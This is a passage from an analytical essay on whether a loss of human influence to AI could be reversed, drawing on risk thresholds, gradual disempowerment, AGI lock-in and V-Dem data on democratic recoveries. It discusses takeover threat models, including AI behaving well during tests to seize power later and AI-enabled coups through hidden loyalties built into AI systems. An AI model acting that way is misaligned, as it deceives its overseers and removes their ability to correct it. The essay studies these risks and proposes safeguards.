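A correction lag of 40 years lowers the acceptable chance from one in four to about one in 120. A permanent harm, counted as a loss of 1,000 years without discounting, lowers it to about one in 3,000. The acceptable chance is higher if learning the truth takes longer, because people who wait give up more years of benefits. If it takes ten years, the acceptable chance of the permanent harm rises to about one in 300.

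The philosopher Price (2023) states in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for the risk that AI might destroy humanity.

Such limits are hard to apply. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. If experts can disagree by a factor of 1,000 about a vehicle they have built and flown, nobody can say with confidence whether the risk from an untried technology is above or below 1 in 3,000.

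The principle could also stop almost anything, since people can imagine a remote disaster from adopting most technologies, and from refusing them. But Price uses it to decide which risks to study seriously, not which technologies to ban, and advises listening to the people with the most relevant expertise. This use is reasonable, and it means that people need better grounds for dismissing a warning of permanent loss than a feeling that it is unlikely.

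### Trial and error without a second try

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the largest possible losses. He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Societies usually deal with dangers by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this approach cannot work for existential risks because nobody could learn from the mistake. People therefore have to foresee the danger and act before the harm occurs, he concluded. Wildavsky's defence of trial and error made the same exception.

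Bostrom's claim follows almost directly from his definition, so it is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much it implies. Joe Carlsmith examined a version of it in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Some researchers fear that people will have only one chance to get AI alignment right, that is, to give powerful AI systems motives that don't lead them to seize power. Carlsmith replies that having only one chance is not alarming in itself. A person who drinks from a new bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't.

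People can also learn from failures that are not fatal. Researchers might catch an AI system attempting to take control, stop it and study what went wrong. And people sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which engineers prepared for by working on similar problems where less was at stake. The fear about AI therefore also depends on the claim that tests of weaker systems will not reveal enough about stronger ones. One possible reason is that an AI system might behave well during tests to gain power later.

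Carlsmith defines the critical moment as the first point at which AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried. People might not know when they had reached it, whereas the engineers of the moon landing knew which flight would attempt the landing. This is a serious problem for the option argument, which assumes that a decision-maker can see when a choice is about to become irreversible.

The danger could also come from many AI systems seeking power separately, without coordinating, as in cases Carlsmith considers. If humanity could lose control through such attempts over a long period, the danger is greater, because the systems would not all have to act at once. But a longer period also gives people more time to notice and correct each attempt before the next, so the danger should be easier to avoid as long as people can still make the corrections.

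## Why a loss of human influence to AI might not be correctable

If people lost control to AI slowly, they would have time to notice, but they could respond only while they still had enough influence to act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could erode that influence. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes their place. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing power, if firms, governments and ordinary users keep choosing AI over people because it is cheaper or better.

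Leaded petrol harmed children but left adults able to ban it. Gradual disempowerment would damage the ability to pass and enforce such bans.

### What institutions need from people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that markets, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, suing or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labour and thought, so an institution that treats people badly enough damages itself. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than deliberate steering. The need is easy to overlook because no society has been without it.

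In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy things mainly because employers need their work, and firms make what people will buy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would households' purchasing power unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. Firms would then have less reason to make what people want, and workers would have little to withhold in a strike.

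Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate and why. AI can increasingly do both kinds of work, so Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the workers it displaces will find new work as easily as those displaced by earlier machines did.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues count this among the causes of democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. They contrast such countries with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of their citizens' taxes. Citizens there take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become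 as indifferent to its citizens as a rentier state.

Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or let the regime fall. Automated forces might never refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow.

Culture depends on people to pass on its ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined its followers has tended to disappear with them. This limit on the damage would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves. People also need time to learn to resist new forms of manipulation, as they did with spam and online propaganda, and AI could produce new forms faster than people learn.

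### Why people might not stop it

Each step towards disempowerment could look sensible to the people taking it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that does not. Governments face the same pressure from rival countries. Students have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

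Companies can influence both the governments expected to restrain markets and the voters expected to restrain those governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to shape policy and public attitudes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to do the same.

A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens would then rely on the state for their income. They would need political influence to protect that income, and they would be losing influence because the state no longer depended on them.

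The early stages of a loss of human influence might look like success. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A government that watched wages would see them rise for years. Inspectors of asbestos factories once took similar reassurance from healthy new recruits.

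People might also remain well off while directing a shrinking share of the economy, which would increasingly serve the needs of AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment would cause no deaths or illnesses for researchers to count, so a warning about it would be harder to prove than any warning about lead.

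### What ended lead, smoking and unsafe cars

Past corrections show which forms of influence people would need to keep. For leaded petrol, researchers found the evidence of harm, and American rules on exhaust pushed drivers towards unleaded petrol. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol after a maker of the additive challenged them. Consumers contributed little until their new cars required unleaded petrol.

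Smoking declined largely because people quit, after cohort studies and official reports had convinced them of the danger. Legislators added taxes and smoking bans. Lawsuits by American states led to a settlement in 1998 under which the tobacco companies paid the states and accepted limits on advertising.

For cars, engineers supplied the evidence and several states acted on it first. Congress followed in 1966, a year after the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Buyers again had the least influence, since most did not wear the seat belts they had.

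| Source of influence | Where it mattered | Why it might weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Lead, smoking, cars | They come to rely on AI systems that few people can check |
| Voters and legislators | Lead, smoking, cars | Governments no longer need citizens' taxes or cooperation |
| Courts and juries | Lead, smoking, asbestos | The law becomes too complex to use without AI |
| Buyers | Smoking | Households control less of the economy's spending |
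| Workers and unions | Asbestos | Employers can replace strikers with AI |

A loss of human influence to AI would not weaken strikes, boycotts and research equally. Strikes would fail first, because they depend directly on employers needing workers. A consumer boycott would still hurt a cigarette company, which has to sell to people, but not a firm whose customers are other firms. Research might even improve for a time, because AI could make large studies of subtle harms much cheaper. But the smoking deaths after 1964 show how little it can help to know about a harm when action is slow.

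Voters, legislators and courts did the most to correct earlier slow harms, so the argument that a loss of human influence to AI might not be correctable depends mainly on whether they would keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. The history of lead gives some reason to doubt the argument, because it shows that a state can serve people it does not need. Small children did no work, paid no taxes and could not vote, yet governments eventually protected them from lead.

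Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the children had parents who worked and voted, and that the state would need the children later. The historical cases can't show whether they would be right, because governments in all of them still depended on most adults.

Rentier states come closer to a test, but many of them were undemocratic before they had oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state gains another source of income. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to run its hospitals and armed forces, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed its people for almost nothing.

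### Low influence and permanent loss

Even if AI greatly reduced people's influence, they might later regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on separating the size of a loss from its permanence. They describe how much influence people have at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1, and separately define the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence after a hazardous process has begun. A low value on the scale does not indicate whether the loss will last.

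The chance of a permanent loss is a product:

P(permanent loss) = P(severe loss) × P(no recovery, given a severe loss)

As an invented example, suppose that someone finds the economic argument convincing and puts the chance of a severe loss at 50%, but thinks that people would recover nine times out of ten. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. That is still well above the highest acceptable chance of permanent harm in the earlier example of a technology that people could delay for a year, which was below 1%. Evidence that AI is replacing workers can raise the estimated chance of a severe loss without changing the estimated chance of recovery.

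Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for the second number. Anyone who claims that a loss of human influence is permanent has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Showing that people have delegated decisions to AI is not enough, because they may keep the right to take those decisions back. A long period without recovery is not enough either, because recovery might still come.

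The claim also has to specify whose influence is lost and over what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, a city might let AI run its buses but keep the power to decide how much to spend on them. One group may also stay in control while others lose it, so it can be misleading to treat humanity as a single unit. If a few owners of AI companies directed everything, some humans would still be in control, but most would not.

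According to Chin and colleagues, control requires a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to overcome obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit the overall aim. It also requires the ability to change goals. Britain did not intervene effectively on asbestos after 1931, but Parliament could still change the rules and eventually did. A society that could no longer change its goals would be unable to repair failures in the other requirements.

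*Gradual Disempowerment* mostly explains why people's influence would fall, and says much less about why the fall would be permanent. Its best argument for permanence is that even the worst regimes of the past needed people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime run by AI might not collapse for that reason. That would remove one way bad regimes have ended, but they can also end because of war, division among the rulers, or rulers changing their minds.

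*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes another way the loss could become permanent. Governments that focus on visible crises move money and experts away from long-term problems. They then delegate more decisions to AI, and officials lose the skills to question it. Once those skills fall below some threshold, rebuilding them takes more resources than any government focused on the next crisis will commit. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if they adopt safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions.

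These dates follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence about when, or whether, governments will reach such a threshold. British factory inspection is a partial counterexample, because outside pressure revived it after decades of weakness. But that pressure came from people who still had influence of their own, so Sahoo's mechanism works only if the decline affects journalists, politicians and inspectors at about the same time.

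### How AI could make power permanent

Lock-in is a state of affairs that keeps itself in place and resists later attempts to change it. The essay *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it more broadly, as a point after which there is much less uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

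The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument and adds to it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government that wanted to enforce a constitution forever could train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. It could put this AGI in charge of the police and army, or build robots that obey it, and store copies in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could periodically reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

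Power has often changed hands because rulers died and their successors wanted something else. AI could remove this limit too. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI that closely imitated his personality and filling the government, police and army with copies of it. Rulers might also live much longer. They might choose the values of the next generation of AI systems, and perhaps of children, and would then not need to watch a population designed to support them.

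Other changes could protect rulers from surprises. New inventions have often upset the existing order, but there may be few left to make once technology is very advanced. Foreign rivals would matter less if one country dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no state could conquer another.

Rulers would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for 10 years could use them to make itself secure for 20 more, then for 40, and so on. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this step. If a government has a 90% chance of surviving each period and every period is twice as long as the last, seven periods cover 1,270 years, and the chance of surviving them all is

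0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

If the periods stay at 10 years, the same 1,270 years contain 127 of them, and the chance of surviving them all falls to about one in 650,000. The argument therefore works only if each period of security produces a longer one. Even if each period is twice as long as the last, the chance of survival keeps falling, so permanent rule would also require the risk in each period to shrink.

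MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He expects the events of this century to settle about a third of the current uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be. His scenarios also assume that someone can build an AGI that reliably keeps the goals its builders give it. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee this. If they learn how, people could use the same methods to build AI representatives that defend their interests. An AGI-enforced constitution might even protect free elections.

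MacAskill's main examples involve rulers who deliberately entrench themselves, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence that nobody intends. But that loss could make entrenchment easier. If workers, soldiers and officials were no longer needed, fewer people could stop a small group that wanted permanent power. The loss of influence could then become permanent, even if it would otherwise have been reversible.

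### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight Institute treats AI as a normal technology, think people will have time to respond. In a 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, not when developers make it more capable. A long chain of steps separates an advance in capability from its use. Slides by Narayanan based on the essay divide this chain into new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation. Companies, regulators and users can intervene at each stage.

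They expect AI's effects on society to unfold over decades, even if AI advances quickly or learns to improve its own design, because many limits on what it can do lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain. Like Wildavsky, they recommend resilience, which they now say should cover gradual, widespread harms as well as catastrophes.

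How fast people adopt AI strongly affects whether they can correct its harms. MacAskill cites 2025 forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. AI has continued to advance quickly since then. If the arrival of AGI were the deadline, people would have had about 20 years from that forecast. American car standards and the agreement to limit CFCs each took less time, but the ban on leaded petrol took 71 years. If adoption takes several more decades, even a slow correction might arrive in time.

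Slow adoption does not ensure that harms are corrected in time. Leaded petrol and cigarettes both spread over decades, and the corrections still came late. The same obstacles that delay adoption can also delay correction, because an agency that takes 50 years to replace its equipment may take as long to change its rules. Slow adoption helps only if people recognise and reverse harmful uses faster than those uses spread.

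Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they do not know what comes after the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today. Kulveit and colleagues are most worried about a world in which institutions barely need people, which may come later. Both could be right about different periods. People might manage AI well for 30 years but, in doing so, hand over so much work to it that they could not manage it in the next 30.

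### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection. Accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to another, but largely leave out the reactions that would slow or reverse the process. People who lose jobs or freedoms organise against whoever they think is responsible. Even a prediction of disempowerment can help prevent it by alarming people into action.

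Jedlička points to signs that this has begun. Activists have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and others have tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI, and won restrictions. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers and farm labourers of the nineteenth century.

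Governments have also begun to respond. China issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023, and the European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024. Jedlička expects countries to keep differing in this way, which makes a uniform worldwide decline in human influence less likely. A country that kept people in charge could also set an example, as countries that banned asbestos early showed others that a country could manage without it.

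These responses show that people can still influence how others use AI, but not that this influence will last. The screenwriters succeeded while studios still needed them, which is when Kulveit and colleagues would expect a strike to work. Laws that limit AI may also be hard to maintain. The more profit a restriction prevents, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps, though useful ones.

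Resistance can also fail. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies that escaped earlier technological dangers might not escape one from systems more intelligent than people.

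His criticism is still a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere at once. It is a stronger reason to doubt that a severe loss of influence would happen than to doubt that such a loss would be permanent, because by then the people who might resist would have fewer means to do so.

### What each side would have to show

Supporters of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis need evidence that votes and courts constrain a state less when it stops needing its people. Studies of countries that suddenly gained oil income could help, especially if they analyzed democracies and dictatorships separately. So could studies of how governments treat groups that contribute little to the economy, such as people who are severely disabled. If those groups keep their rights mainly because others are willing to defend them, it is unclear whether anyone would defend those rights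 once nearly everyone contributed little.

Supporters of this view also need to explain specifically why the loss would be permanent. The most detailed explanation available is lock-in through an AGI that enforces a constitution, but that requires someone to build the AGI and keep it working. If human influence declined gradually without anyone controlling the process, there might be no such enforcer, and supporters would have to explain what would stop people from reversing the decline.

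Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that resilience survives when the institutions that provide it use AI themselves. A regulator that relies on AI to inspect AI companies may respond faster, but it may also be unable to tell when its tools are wrong. One test would be to switch the tools off occasionally and see whether the staff can still do the work. For Jedlička's argument, the important evidence would be protests and laws that changed how firms used AI, and whose effects lasted after the firms no longer needed the protesters.

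Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements that could give early warning, including labour's share of the economy, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation, and how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Researchers can convert a blood lead level into a rough loss of IQ points, but nobody knows how far labour's share could fall before voters lost their influence over governments.

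## How often entrenched power has been reversed

The chance of recovering from a severe loss of influence is hard to estimate, but people have lost political power many times. Rulers have rigged elections, packed courts and abolished parliaments, and some countries later restored their democracies. Researchers can study how often countries recovered, and how completely.

The largest body of evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' politics. It combines their ratings into an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1, which covers fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses this index to identify every decline in democracy since 1900 that a country soon reversed. V-Dem now calls these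 reversals U-turns.

### How V-Dem counts U-turns

A decline counts if a country's score falls by at least 0.10 in total. For a U-turn, the score must then rise by at least 0.10, and the rise must begin within five years after the decline ends. Nord and colleagues chose five years because it gives most countries time for at least one election. They also thought a much later recovery would have little to do with the original decline.

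A study of declines in democracy between 1900 and 2022 found 98 U-turns in 65 countries, or 48% of the 204 declines that had ended. The share was 42% before the mid-1990s (66 of 158) and 70% afterwards (32 of 46). In the version published in 2025, the overall share rises to 52% and the share for the recent period to 73%. Of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, 39 passed through autocracy, and almost all of those countries became democracies again.

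On average, the score fell by 0.24 over about three years, stayed low for a little over two, and then rose by 0.27 over nearly four. Counting the years at the low level, recovery therefore took about twice as long as the decline. In 91 of the 98 cases (93%), the country ended up with roughly its earlier score or a higher one.

The 70% figure for recent decades is probably too high because it leaves out 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022. If none of them ended in a U-turn, the recent share would be 32 of 86, or 37%. A slow decline can stay in the excluded group for many years, while a quick reversal enters the count at once. Lists of corrected hazards have the same bias.

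The definition of "restored" is also loose. A country whose score fell by 0.19 and then rose by 0.10 would count as restored, despite regaining only about half of what it lost. More than half of the U-turns (54 of 98) began in countries that were already autocracies, where restoration could mean returning to a milder dictatorship. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* finds that few, if any, countries recovering from such declines have regained their earlier quality of democracy. This finding and the reported restorations can both be true because a country can count as restored without a full recovery.

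In another respect, the figures understate how often people regain power, because a decline without a U-turn is not necessarily permanent. Nord and colleagues give fascist Italy, Pinochet's Chile and Marcos's Philippines as examples of durable authoritarian rule, but all three regimes eventually fell. Chile returned to democracy in 1990, almost 17 years after the coup.

### The same recoveries five years later

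Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, used V-Dem's data to reach a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the U-turns that ended in democracy and followed each country for another five years. A recovery passed their test if the score fell by no more than 0.05 in that time. Nearly 90% of recoveries since 1994 have failed.

| | Nord and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
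|---|---|---|
| Cases | 98 U-turns of all kinds | 40 U-turns that ended in democracy |
| When they judge the result | When the recovery ends | Five years later |
| Score they compare it with | The score before the decline | The score at the end of the recovery |
| Largest fall allowed | Just under 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Share that passed | 93% | 81.8% before 1994, about 10% since |

Bianchi and colleagues count 21 U-turns since 1994, of which 2 lasted. They give the share as 10.5%, though 2 of 21 is 9.5%. Five of the 21 ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. Excluding them leaves 2 successes among 16 cases, or 12.5%. Even if all five lasted, the share would be only a third, far below the 81.8% for earlier decades.

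The two successes were Malawi and Mali. Both stopped being democracies in the sixth year, so extending the test by one year would have left no successes.

The two studies can classify the same country differently. Suppose a country's score falls from 0.60 to 0.35, recovers to 0.58, and slips to 0.52 three years later. Nord and colleagues would count it as restored because 0.58 is close to 0.60, but Bianchi and colleagues would count it as a failure because its score later fell by 0.06. Both teams would still consider it a democracy, since their cutoff is about 0.5, and the slip would be too small for V-Dem to record as a new decline.

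The critics' test is also hard to pass because V-Dem dates the end of a recovery to the last year in which the score was still improving, so the five years start from a high point and some slippage is likely. Bianchi and colleagues do not compare these countries with democracies that had no recent decline, many of which slipped in the same period. So "nearly 90%" overstates how many recoveries collapsed, and the 93% does not measure whether they lasted. Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025), which re-examined the data and interviewed both teams, also concluded that their findings are more consistent than they seem.

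Both studies rely on experts' judgement. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes Little and Meng's objection that experts' standards may have changed over time. If experts have become stricter, recent recoveries would look less durable than older ones even if nothing else had changed. A test that depends on a change of 0.05 is especially sensitive to this.

Argentina's history shows how much the results depend on when the count starts and stops. Between 1950 and 1974 it had three U-turns, each returning it to roughly its earlier score. A coup ended each recovery within about two years. The last of these coups, in 1976, brought the most repressive dictatorship in the country's history, which fell in 1983. Argentina has been a democracy ever since, but both studies leave out this recovery, its most durable, because it began six years after the decline ended, one year too late to count as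 a U-turn.

### Why recoveries slip

Winning an election does not remove the people and laws that the previous government left behind. Poland's Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyal judges after 2015. After the party lost power in 2023, the tribunal and a president allied with the party obstructed the new government's reforms. In 2025, another candidate backed by the party won the presidency. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues), Poland is still below its 2015 level of democracy.

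Removing loyalists by the proper procedures takes years, and voters may lose patience. Reformers can move faster by breaking the rules, but that weakens the rule of law they promised to restore.

New leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema won Zambia's 2021 election after his predecessor had jailed him on false charges. His government decriminalised criticism of the president, but later stopped opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. Zambia returned to democracy in 2022 but was an autocracy again by 2025, as Bianchi and colleagues had feared.

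They also warn that each authoritarian period may make the next recovery harder. The recent history of Sri Lanka, one of the countries they discuss, suggests that this need not happen. Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the presidency in 2015, but his successor tried to make him prime minister in 2018, and his brother won the next presidential election. Protests during an economic crisis drove the brother from office in 2022. By 2025 Sri Lanka had its highest democracy score ever. A country whose recovery fails the five-year test can still have a better one later, as long as its people are able to try again.

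### Slow declines and the ten-year limit

Gradual disempowerment would be a slow decline, and slow declines have been harder to reverse than sudden ones. A parliament suspended in a coup can return when the soldiers leave, but a government that spends ten years replacing judges, editors and election officials leaves fewer working institutions to restore. Among U-turns, in which democracy declines and then recovers, the seven that restored the least democracy had declines lasting 5.6 years on average, about twice as long as usual.

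A 2025 brief from the V-Dem Institute covers 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in about 80% of them, and 46% ended in a U-turn after a breakdown. But when a decline had lasted more than ten years, no country except possibly Bolivia had returned from a breakdown to its earlier level of democracy. According to the brief, reversal becomes close to impossible after that point.

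That conclusion is too strong because it rests on a few long declines, several of which are still going on. It also leaves largely open how long an autocracy can last once the decline is over. Chile's democracy collapsed quickly but took a generation to return. Bolivia became a democracy again in 2021, and in 2025 voters ended nearly 20 years of rule by the party that had overseen the decline.

Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, and by 2018 V-Dem classed it as an autocracy. Of the countries whose democracies were declining in 2025, none had lost more of its score on V-Dem's broader index of liberal democracy, which also measures courts and civil liberties. Yet Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May.

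OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) reports that Magyar has a majority large enough to change the constitution, so he can legally dismantle much of what Orbán built. Poland's reformers had no such majority. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes energetic progress despite occasional stumbles. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele (2026) considers undoing the damage harder than winning the election. Sixteen years of entrenchment did not stop voters from removing the government, but it is too early to know whether Hungary will regain its old score.

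There is also little evidence that autocracies are naturally more stable than democracies. Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, find that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears once the analysis accounts for the mix of regimes in different historical periods.

### Forced labour in Peru

People who regain power may not recover what they lost while others held it. The economist Melissa Dell measured one such loss in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). Under the mita, which lasted from 1573 to 1812, Spain's colonial government forced more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines.

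Dell compared districts just inside the old boundary with districts just outside it. Comparing all the affected districts with the rest of Peru would be misleading, because the Spanish chose communities partly for their altitude and distance from the mines. She left out stretches where the land rose or fell steeply at the boundary, so that the two sides had similar terrain. If nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary, a sudden difference in living standards there is probably due to the mita.

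Nearly two centuries after the mita was abolished, households inside its boundary consumed about 25% less than those outside, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher. The mita's effects had continued through land ownership and public services. The colonial government had discouraged large estates inside the boundary because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, big landowners had secure property and enough influence to obtain roads. Districts inside still had fewer road connections and more subsistence farmers.

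This loss counts as recoverable for the region under the definition used for other harms, because a government can build roads and schools, but it was irreversible for the generations who lived and died there in the meantime.

Many studies have since traced present-day differences to events centuries ago, and some of their results may be spurious. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred districts are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 such studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, the random numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real variable did.

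Dell's design reduces this problem by comparing close neighbours, but it relies on a single boundary, and some other difference between the two sides could account for part of the gap. Researchers are also more likely to write about places where the effects of an old injustice are still visible than about places where they have faded. Dell's study is good evidence that the damage can outlast the institution by centuries, but it cannot show how often that happens.

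Family wealth seems to have faded more. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti's *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2021) matched surnames in Florence's tax records of 1427 with those of 2011. People whose surnames had belonged to high earners (the 90th percentile) in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than people whose surnames had belonged to low earners (the 10th). A similar comparison for wealth gave a gap of more than 10%.

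The tax records are unusually good, but people can share a surname without sharing ancestors, which would make the link between generations look weaker than it is. The data also omit families that left Florence. Even so, a gap of 5% after almost six centuries is small, so rich families kept a detectable advantage but nothing close to permanent control.

### What the reversals depended on

Most recent U-turns combined working institutions with collective action. The V-Dem brief finds that fair elections and independent election authorities played a role in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Independent courts also helped, but legislatures could do little once a decline had begun. Opposition parties did best when they formed a broad coalition early. Mass protests often worked too, though they sometimes provoked more repression. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel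 democratic resurgence* lists similar conditions, including support from abroad, in eight recent cases.

Older reversals relied more on force or on the regime's own soldiers and workers. Allied armies restored democracy in Denmark and the Netherlands after the German occupation. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army turned against Marcos, and other soldiers refused to attack the crowds protecting the rebels. Strikes by Polish workers in 1980 and 1988 helped push the communist government into negotiations that ended its rule.

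A ruler's death can also create an opening to reverse entrenched power, as Franco's did in Spain in 1975, but it does not guarantee one. When Zambia's president Michael Sata died in 2014, the country's democracy had been declining for three years, and it deteriorated further under his successor.

AI might remove some of these routes sooner than others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could do their work instead. They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that governments later adopt. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

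On this account, the first protection to disappear would be soldiers' refusal to follow orders. Strikes by officials would also lose their force. In the accounts of AI lock-in described earlier, a ruler's death would no longer be a protection either, since an AI system could keep enforcing the same aims under any successor. Elections and courts could keep operating but would have trouble enforcing a result the armed forces rejected. Outside pressure might survive longest, because it comes from people the regime doesn't control, unless one country became strong enough to ignore all the others.

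Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not think this is inevitable. They propose that military and government AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that independent experts should check them for hidden loyalties. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But a soldier's conscience is hard for a ruler to change, whereas whoever controls an AI system's training may be able to remove its refusal. The safeguard therefore depends on preventing any one person from controlling that training.

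The historical record can't show how well such safeguards would work. All 204 completed declines in V-Dem's data happened under rulers who needed soldiers, officials and workers. The share of these declines that are reversed, whether 48% or 70%, describes what happens when those people can still withdraw their cooperation. More cases of the same kind would make that figure more precise, but they wouldn't show what would happen under a government that needed almost nobody.

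The record is more informative about the years when rulers still depend on many people despite AI, because a loss of influence then would resemble the declines in democracy that V-Dem has measured. In the successful U-turns that began in democracies, the decline stopped after about four years on average and began to reverse after about six, roughly the length of one electoral cycle.
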